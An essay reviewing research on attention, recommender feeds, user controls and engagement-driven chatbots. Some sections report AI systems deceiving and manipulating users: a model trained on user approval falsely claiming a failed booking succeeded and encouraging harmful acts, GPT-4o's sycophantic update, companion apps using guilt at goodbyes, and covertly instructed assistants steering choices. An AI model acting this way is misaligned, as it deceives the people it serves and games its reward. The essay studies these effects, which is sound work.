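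*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which argues that human attention is declining while AI systems handle ever longer texts, cites a much more dramatic finding, that adolescents who watched short videos for more than three hours a day scored two standard deviations below others of their age. The correlation of −0.38 in the pooled studies would predict a gap that large only in someone whose use was more than five standard deviations above average, which almost nobody's is. Three hours a day is not that rare among teenagers, so the finding is hard to reconcile with those studies.

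Experiments have found effects soon after viewing. In *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, students who watched short videos for 40 minutes became worse at remembering to do what they had intended. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* reports preliminary evidence that, after watching, people make less use of advance cues to prepare for a new task. These results suggest that scrolling just before an exam is a bad idea, but they don't show that a year of scrolling permanently harms concentration.

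### Two weeks without mobile internet

The best evidence on cause comes from *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial of 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. One group used the app in the first fortnight and the other in the second, so each served as a comparison for the other.

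The attention test was a five-minute task in which people pressed a key for pictures of cities but not for pictures of mountains, which made up one in ten. Higher scores mean more accurate responses. The fortnight with the block is in bold.

| | At the start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone use per day, first group | 314 minutes | **161 minutes** | 265 minutes |
| Phone use per day, second group | 336 minutes | 322 minutes | **190 minutes** |
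| Attention score, first group | 2.75 | **2.91** | 2.85 |
| Attention score, second group | 2.85 | 2.81 | **3.00** |

Each group's attention improved during its two weeks offline. The gain was small by the usual standards of psychology, but Castelo and colleagues estimate that it was about as large as the usual decline over ten years of ageing. Practice doesn't explain the gain, because the second group took the test twice before going offline and did no better the second time.

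Expectation may explain some of the improvement, since everyone knew what the study was about and 83% were keen to use their phones less. The second group reported fewer lapses of attention after the first two weeks, before anything had changed for them. Their scores on the task did not improve, so the task is a more trustworthy measure than the participants' own reports. About a third of the participants also dropped out, and those who stayed had better attention to begin with.

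The trial suggests that constant access to the internet lowers people's attention somewhat and that much of the loss is reversible, since two weeks would hardly be enough to repair lasting damage. It can't show that feeds caused the loss, because the app also blocked email, maps and news. Spending more time outdoors, exercising, seeing other people and sleeping more helped to explain why people felt happier, but none of these explained the gain in attention.

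Only 119 people, about a quarter of those who committed to the block, kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days. That fits the view that people struggle to act on their own plans, but many never installed the app, and a phone without maps or banking is inconvenient regardless of temptation.

### What users learn

Even if people can concentrate as well as ever, they could still fall behind systems that keep improving. Whether they fall behind depends on how well they learn to handle those systems.

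Some users deliberately manage what a service learns about them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues built a music player and told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often. Nearly half of the participants said they adjusted their behaviour on real services too, and some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them.

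In the two-selves model, someone who scrolls past a tempting piece of gossip to keep gossip out of tomorrow's feed is letting the reflective self train the system. If the system then shows less gossip, its learning has helped the user. But the tactic works only if people know which signals the system uses. X's model also predicts lingering, so a person who stares at a post for ten seconds without clicking may get more like it. The tactic also requires restraint at the moment of temptation, so it works best for people who already have self-control and need it least.

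People habituate without effort, responding less and less to anything they see repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues found that over three weeks, people increasingly disregarded security warnings that always looked the same. This increase was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Notifications probably work similarly, so a company could slow habituation by varying them. Such changes don't affect people who have switched notifications off, at least until the company adds a new kind that is on by default.

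Age and experience don't seem to solve the problem. Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's College London, says in the college's *Are attention spans really collapsing?* that middle-aged people are as likely as the young to say they can't stop checking their phones when they should be focusing on something else. About six in ten report this. The comparison is imperfect, since today's fifty-year-olds did not grow up with smartphones. But members of the control group in the 2020 time-limit experiment had used these apps for years and still kept underestimating how much they would use them.

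People also leave, though often slowly. For 21 months, Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov (2018) varied how many advertisements almost 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, an internet radio service. Those who heard more advertisements listened less, and some stopped altogether. The full effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown. A company that judges a change by a week-long test can therefore miss most of the harm to its own business, and the published A/B tests may largely miss users' learning.

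Social media use may be falling more widely. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries by the research company GWI. In those surveys, daily time on social media fell by almost 10% between 2022 and the end of 2024, most sharply among teenagers and people in their twenties. It was still rising in North America, and Meta has since reported gains on its own apps. People may be learning to resist, or they may be bored or still dropping habits they formed in the pandemic.

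### Whether learning can keep pace

A system that retrains continually may not outpace even a person who changes habits once a year, because it has to learn about the person from what it records, and that knowledge may not carry over to new situations. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.734 without any information about the person and 0.629 for random guesses.

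This result suggests that survey answers are a poor basis for building Harris's voodoo doll. A feed has an easier task because it can adjust within a few taps after a user changes, without having to predict the change. But it can't learn from a phone left in the kitchen overnight, so people are most likely to keep pace when they learn a simple rule about when to use a service.

In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang showed how to measure what users learn from search advertisements. They gave groups of people different advertisements for a period and then gave them all the same ones, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. Those who had seen worse advertisements had become less willing to click on any. Because of this learning, Google later halved the number of advertisements on its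 mobile search pages.

Keeping some users on an old ranking model would help to show whether a feed's gains are levelling off. It could also show what users learn, if the company regularly asked all users how long they meant to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users on both the old and the updated models began by staying 20 minutes a day longer than they intended. After two years, the old-model group overran by 12 minutes and the updated-model group by 22. The old-model group would seem to have learned to cut its overrun by 8 minutes, while the updates would have added 10 minutes to the other group's, more than cancelling the benefit of learning. If the updated-model group overran by 15 minutes instead, users' learning would have more than offset the updates.

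The company would have to count people who quit, because they may include the best learners, and leaving them out could make people look worse at learning than they are. It would also have to check whether the old model had become dull, by giving it to newcomers in the second year. If the newcomers overran by 20 minutes, the experienced users had learned something, but if they overran by only 12, the feed had become less compelling to everyone.

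## Whether chatbots and generated media widen the gap

Most evidence on how users learn to resist comes from feeds, notifications and advertisements. A feed can only choose from existing material, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies and can adjust each one to the reader. Harris expects this to widen the gap. It could also narrow it, because someone who opens a chatbot usually wants a particular thing and can tell whether they got it.

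### From choosing an item to making one

Even a recommender that has worked out exactly what a viewer would like can only choose from what already exists. X's system picks from about 1,700 candidate posts, and if none of them is much good, the user still sees the best of those. A generative system could make a new video for one viewer, record how long they watched, and make the next one slightly different.

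Conversation also reveals more about the user. A feed records that someone is still scrolling at one in the morning, while a chatbot's user may type that they can't sleep after a quarrel with their sister. A chatbot can also respond as the user tries to leave, whereas the closest equivalent for a feed is a notification the next day.

None of this matters much unless training rewards the system for holding people's attention. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then refine it with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This weighting resembles the weighted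 sum behind X's feed.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined an extreme case in which users' approval was the only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the kinds of reply that had earned a thumbs-up.

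In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and gave everyone else sensible answers. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training did little. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the first model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

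The hints were strong, since the researchers wanted the descriptions to imply that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The experiment shows the effect of training on approval when some people approve of harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many people approve of them.

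### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Five months later, OpenAI had a milder form of the problem. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call such flattery and undue agreement sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

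The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, so the company released it.

This is a well-documented case of a proxy failing on a real service. The A/B test made things worse by giving the company a reason to ignore its testers. The case also shows that people can catch such a failure quickly when it is blatant, but a smaller increase in flattery might have passed every test and stayed. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies that use such tests to choose updates will gradually select for models that keep users, whatever the makers intend. Krueger and colleagues' outer layer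 worked in much the same way.

### Where flattery comes from

A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings will get flattery if that is what people prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human judgements between pairs of chatbot replies. People more often preferred the more agreeable reply, but the margin was only 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

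Personal information had a clearer effect. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate at which 14 models wrongly agreed with a claim by about 7 percentage points on average. Companies are making chatbots more personal. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that such changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

Some measures of flattery may count ordinary courtesy as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that replies that scored high on "social sycophancy" also scored high on receptiveness, a quality that helps people talk across disagreements. A chatbot that acknowledges someone's anger before disagreeing with them could be scored as sycophantic.

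Even so, a company can benefit from a chatbot that flatters its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on personal conflicts in which people who dealt with a flattering model trusted it more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when they read a hypothetical chat and by 10% when they had a live one. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have missed this harm.

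Knowing about flattery may not be enough to protect users from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who suspects that the chatbot flatters but doesn't know how much. This user quickly becomes sceptical of a chatbot that flatters extremely, but can still come to believe false things if it flatters about as much as they expected. This result is theoretical, though it fits how quickly OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

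### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Flattery and warmth could lose their appeal with time, as warnings and notifications do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this on 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how hard it tried to form a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming emotions and showing interest in the user. They did so by adding a fixed list of numbers, *v*, to the model's internal state:

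new state = old state + λv,

where λ ran from −1 for a cold, formal chatbot to +1 for a very warm one.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and had also come to like the cold ones better. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Moderate warmth was the most appealing, so a company couldn't keep gaining by making its chatbot warmer.

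By contrast, attachment grew. People with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Yet a month of daily use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health, compared with a single session. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also find in addiction. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. But the result is a good reason to distrust ratings based on first impressions, which developers commonly use in training.

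Chatbot makers seem to be making their models warmer anyway. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies sell some chatbots as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these companions do when a user says goodbye. They had a language model exchange four pairs of messages with each of six popular apps and then announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app.

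In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a refusal to let them go. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, never did it.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

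| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
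| A plea not to abandon the companion | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain the extra time. About three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot. These results are strong evidence that a chatbot can take time from people who have just decided to stop, which a feed cannot do as directly.

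The hint was the most effective tactic, and it didn't measurably increase people's desire to quit, so it had no measurable downside for the company. Users might quit over clumsy manipulation but tolerate the subtle kind. But each person encountered the hint only once, and regular users may learn to ignore it if the "one more thing" is never worth hearing.

The amounts of time are also small. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots and with Flourish, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye. If the audited apps are similar, emotional pressure at parting would affect roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The audit doesn't show where the pressure came from. A company may have written it into the chatbot's instructions or rewarded it in training, but a model trained on a lot of melodramatic fiction might produce it without either, especially when playing a possessive character that another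 user invented.

### Open argument and covert influence

If chatbots can hold people's attention in conversation, they might also change what people believe. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change British participants' views on policy. The AI systems were more persuasive than the people, who included 56 debaters who had prepared for hours and had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In another experiment, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

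The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had studied its methods fell from 4.1 points to zero.

In all these contests, participants had agreed to discuss the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This continued for eight weeks. Another group used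 an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The table converts both studies' results to a 100-point scale of agreement. The American study used a five-point scale, whose ends are four points apart, so its shifts of 0.49 and 0.05 become about 12 and 1.

| Persuader | Setting | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | One conversation, British policy | 4.7 |
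| Elite debater | One conversation, British policy | 8.3 |
| AI | One conversation, British policy | 12.9 |
| AI, openly persuasive | One conversation, basic income | About 12 |
| AI, covert | Eight weeks of use, basic income | About 1 |

Velez and colleagues also estimated how many people would have moved to the chatbot's side in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

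Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to help bring it up. But even people who did see it changed their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. They got a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

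The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight away. In a side experiment on views of social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell by 40% in three weeks. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

These results are strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's politics. AI persuades through long, dense argument, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't use much of it. Even with the restrained version, people were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less inclined to keep using it. A feed may be better suited to hidden influence because it can change what people see on every topic without arguing for anything. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved views by 0.12 standard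 deviations, compared with 0.034 for the covert chatbot, though the two experiments covered different issues.

The researchers kept their chatbot subtle and changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade. A shift of even one percentage point could decide a close election.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Hidden influence should work better when the user has asked for advice on the same thing the chatbot is meant to influence. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* with 233 people, who considered either purchases or personal problems such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, and others had one with secret instructions to promote a harmful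 option.

With the manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 62% of purchasing decisions. The paper gives the rate for the neutral assistant as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another. For personal problems, the rates were 42.3% with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. Giving the manipulative assistant a set of established psychological tactics made no clear difference, so this kind of manipulation takes little expertise. More than 85% of people who used the version without those tactics described it as helpful.

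The choices were hypothetical, and people may take more care with their own money. The study also had no human salesperson for comparison. Most importantly, the researchers told the assistants what to promote, so the results show what a company could do with a chatbot, not what a chatbot learns to do by itself. Even so, the results are more worrying than the political ones, because users give a shopping assistant a chance to persuade them every time they ask it for help.

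### Generated feeds and personal agents

Companies have begun to put both abilities into mass products. Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025. The next month, Zuckerberg told investors that its use was growing quickly from week to week (Meta, 2025). This early growth doesn't show that generated videos hold people's attention better than filmed ones. A good way to test that would be to use the same ranking model for two groups of users and add generated videos to the pool for only one group.

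Personalising a feed by generating a separate video for each viewer also has drawbacks. The company has to pay for each video, and it can't learn from how thousands of people respond to the same one. For now, it may be cheaper to let users generate many videos and have an ordinary recommender choose which to show each viewer. That changes the supply of videos more than the method of personalising the feed.

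Personal agents act on a user's behalf. Meta launched one, Muse, in September and promised to keep conversations away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from a few weeks later, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and over 4 million used it in some way. By comparison, 3.5 billion people were using at least one of Meta's apps every day in late 2025.

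An agent that books a holiday in two minutes could save its user an evening and, by that measure, narrow the gap. But Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively" helps people and suggests ideas, so it can also start conversations. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than the company's apps. If a company earned that money through commissions, it would care less about the user's time than about which hotel they booked. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that people would often fail to notice a biased recommendation. OpenAI's agents can now pay for things too, although the user reviews and authorises each purchase, according to OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran*.

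### Whether subscriptions change the incentive

Many chatbot makers sell subscriptions, which should weaken their incentive to prolong conversations, because they pay for the computing power behind each reply. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and ten more hours of chat cost the company $1, those hours would have to raise the chance of renewal by more than five percentage points to make a profit within a month. But every extra hour from a free user who sees advertisements could earn the company money.

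OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes a similar argument. The company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It has also added break reminders to long sessions. But it tracks whether people return each day, week and month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a good measure of whether a chatbot helps people with spreadsheets, because they would stop coming back if the help were poor. The measure works less well for companionship. In the month-long British trial, people grew more attached to a chatbot that did them no measurable good.

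Comparing the companion apps gives only a rough test of whether advertising affects how much emotional pressure they use. The three that carried advertisements used it in 43% of their farewells on average, compared with 29% for the two that did not. But Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika reached 31% without them. All five sold premium features, so their makers all had a reason to keep users attached.

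TechRadar's *Latest about ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI moved to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's replies after a user backlash. Such phrasing resembles the hint that kept people longest in the farewell experiment. The report doesn't establish whether it came from training on ratings, from A/B tests or from something else. Subscribers who dislike the phrasing can cancel, which gives OpenAI a reason to remove it, but only if they notice it and mind enough to complain.

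## User controls and feeds built for other goals

Users can cancel a subscription, but most feeds also offer finer controls, such as time limits and buttons for rejecting a video. Few people use them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms, most of which said that no more than a few percent of their users used any ranking control apart from following accounts.

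### Time limits and notifications

When people in the 2020 experiment set their own daily limits, their use fell by 16%, but most could not override the limits immediately. The limits built into apps are often easier to override. Most of the teenagers in *A Necessary Evil* (2026) expected a limit to monitor their use, though some thought it would close the app or lock them out. One snoozed a break reminder during the test and kept scrolling. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) found that Instagram, YouTube and TikTok use different names for their screen-time controls and make people visit separate pages to finish a single task.

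Participants in the regret study by Ahmed and colleagues explained why limits had failed them. Some had found a way round the limit, and after one bypass it never worked as well again. Others stopped noticing the alerts or defied them. Some complained that timers don't distinguish useful viewing from the kind they regret. Limiting only part of an app may help with that, because someone who limits the feed can still answer messages. Guo and colleagues cite research in which limits on single features, such as the feed, reduced passive viewing more than limits on the whole app.

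Turning off notifications reduces interruptions, but it may not reduce total use. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* cites a study in which 221 students reported less inattention when their alerts were off. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. They used Facebook less at first, but their use slowly recovered, and by the end they were using it more than people who got the usual number. They were also more satisfied.

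### Buttons for rejecting a video

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) is the best-known test of "not interested" buttons. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Pressing it secretly triggered one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for each person. Mozilla, the non-profit that ran the study, then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected.

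Two later papers used simulated users that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested YouTube, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested TikTok.

| Service and users | Action | Fall in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 22,722 volunteers | "Not interested" | 11% |
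| | "Dislike" | 12% |
| | Remove from watch history | 29% |
| | "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| YouTube homepage, simulated users | "Not interested" | 88% |
| TikTok, simulated users | "Not interested" | 84% |
| | Skipping the videos | 48% |

The gap between 11% and 88% for the same button probably comes from how people behave after pressing it. The simulated YouTube users repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, and some may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The button can therefore work well for a very persistent person, but most people won't use it that way. It also had little effect on the suggestions YouTube shows beside a video.

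Even users who persistently reject a topic may see it return. In the TikTok test, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. The topic came back in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button and in 11 of 15 for those that had only skipped. A user whose interest has returned would welcome this, but someone who gave in once may not.

In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know the "Not interested" button existed, and TikTok puts its version in the share menu or behind a long press. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), about 29% of a sample of Kuaishou users rejected or reported at least one video in a month, during which the average user watched more than 7,000. These rare clicks can still help people who never make them. When Facebook used such clicks to predict which posts people would dislike, users'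 ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

### Resets and chronological feeds

TikTok also lets people refresh their feed and start again. Researchers know little about how well this works, but a reset probably lasts only as long as the user keeps up new viewing habits. In its first 200 videos, the test account that watched cooking got about five times as many cooking videos as a new account that skipped everything.

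Switching to a chronological feed has a larger, lasting effect. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that some users kept on such feeds for months or years continued to spend much less time on the service. On Twitter, such users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A short test can miss most of this effect. In one Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days but was still falling when the test ended.

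A feed that people spend less time on can still be worse, because ranking systems also filter out poor material. In the 2020 election experiment, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Few people choose to switch to a chronological feed. Researchers estimated in 2022 that 1% to 10% of Twitter's users had opted out of its ranked feed.

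### Why defaults matter more than settings

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. An internal Meta document from 2021, later released in a court case, shows how much it can matter. When people had to change the setting themselves to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

Suppose a time limit reduces use by 16% for anyone who has it. If 3% of users turn it on, average use falls by about 0.5%. If it is on by default and 35% keep it, average use falls by 5.6%, more than ten times as much. The true difference would probably be smaller, since people who seek out a limit are likely to benefit more from it than people who leave it on.

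The same figures also show that a default isn't necessarily what people want. About 65% of users brought the like counts back, so most evidently disliked the change enough to reverse it. Those who left the counts hidden may have preferred them that way or never noticed. A default helps most when many people want a change but few get round to making it, and when the rest can easily undo it. The effect of the off switch proposed in the EU will also depend heavily on its default setting.

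### Who has to do the work

The main objection to controls is that they require users, the weaker party, to keep defending themselves. If Harris is right that a thousand engineers are working on the other side of the screen, a button is a poor answer. The company decides where to put the button and how much it affects recommendations, and can change both. One of Mozilla's volunteers complained that "you routinely have to prune things away". Pruning is hardest for the people who need it most, because they struggle to stop watching for long enough to do it.

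Controls do, however, allow for differences among users. Many people in the 2020 experiment wanted no change in their phone use, and a rule that cut everyone's viewing by a fifth would take away time they were happy to spend. A person can also limit short videos but keep watching a cookery channel, which no regulator could arrange for them.

The objection is weaker against controls that require effort less often. Someone who relies on "not interested" has to act whenever an unwanted video appears, but someone who asks a friend to set a passcode has to resist temptation only once. The objection is weaker still against a good default, which requires no decision.

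### Users acting together

One person's clicks also affect what other people see, so users can try to change a feed as a group. Readers on TikTok have organised to interact with books by authors they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

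The paper models when this works. Imagine a table of how much every user likes every item. A recommender can't learn the whole table, so it keeps the strongest patterns of taste and ignores any that are weaker than some limit. For a group of people who all like one item and nothing else,

strength = √(sum of their squared ratings).

Suppose there are 100 popular books, each with 100 fans who rate it 10, and one niche book with four fans who rate it 10. Each popular book has a strength of √(100 × 10²) = 100, and the niche book has √(4 × 10²) = 20. If the limit is 30, the system never learns about the niche book and gives its four fans popular books they don't want.

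Now *c* readers of popular books agree to give the niche book a rating of *r*, though they have no interest in it. The plan is guaranteed to work if *r* is lower than the rating each popular reader gives their favourite, and if

cr² + S − rA√n > L²,

where *S* is the sum of the real fans' squared ratings, *n* is the number of popular books, *L* is the limit, and *A* is the highest total rating that the group gives to any one popular book. (The first two terms together can't count for more than the squared strength of the weakest popular pattern, which is 10,000 here.)

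If one fan of each popular book joins and rates the niche book 5, the left side is 2,500 + 400 − 500 = 2,400. That is well above 30² = 900, so the four niche readers get their book and everyone else still gets their favourite. Only 1% of the popular books' readers have to take part. But if all 100 participants were fans of the same popular book, *A* would rise from 10 to 1,000 and the plan would fail. The system would treat the niche book as a side interest of the popular book's fans and keep recommending the popular book to the niche readers.

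A successful group therefore needs enough members with varied tastes, who exaggerate their interest enough for the system to detect it but not so much that it classifies them as real fans. They also need a rough estimate of that limit, which no company publishes. Fedorova and colleagues show that the method tolerates some error in such estimates. In their simulation using data from the book site Goodreads, a campaign greatly improved recommendations for niche readers while barely affecting overall accuracy, but 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books took part.

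This kind of protest adds engagement without reducing the time people spend, so a company that wants engagement gains from it too. It can correct a feed that neglects some people's tastes, but users who want to be on a service less need to coordinate differently, such as by leaving together, which many students said they would pay for. People with worse motives can also use the same technique. Platforms already limit the influence of reports and blocks because organised groups use them to bury posts they dislike.

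### An assistant on the user's side

If people are outmatched because they face a machine alone, one remedy is to give them software of their own. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that does much of the pruning of YouTube Shorts for its users. Users write what they want to see more of or avoid, such as more science facts or fewer video games. A language model describes each video, and the extension compares the description with those wishes. It asks users about uncertain cases as they scroll and suggests new wishes based on their behaviour. It then simulates viewing in the background to steer YouTube's recommender, and inserts or removes videos on the page.

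In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to update their wishes and start the background viewing themselves.

| | Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing wishes, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that users wanted to see more of | 49% | 20% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 59% | 21% |

The comparison group wrote about as many wishes over the ten days but almost never revised them, and one person forgot the tool existed. This is small but good evidence that an assistant can take over work that people won't keep doing. However, Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people saw of the content they had asked to avoid. Participants mostly asked for topics and seldom for help with pacing or compulsive use. One said the feed still gave "that nice dopamine rush", so a better-matched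 feed could keep some people watching longer.

Other tools let people write the ranking rules. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* notes that users of the social network Bluesky can build feeds from topics, keywords and authors and share them. *Alexandria* (2025) re-ranks posts by values that the user picks. Language models shown a re-ranked feed and an ordinary one identified the re-ranked one 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The tool therefore changes the feed in the intended direction, but the test doesn't show that people prefer the result.

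Some people don't want a feed to follow their instructions all the time. *PILOT* (2025) gave ten people several ways to shape a feed. One person wanted about 10% of it chosen without regard to their instructions. Only four people wrote a request in plain language, while nine used simple buttons on individual posts.

Somebody also has to choose an assistant's objective. The rankers that Stray and colleagues tested were designed mostly to reduce political hostility. Two of them, which added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, made people's reported experiences slightly worse. Researchers may reasonably accept that in exchange for calmer politics, but a user who installed such a tool to have a better evening would not get what they wanted. A company that earned commissions could bias its assistant towards the products it sold.

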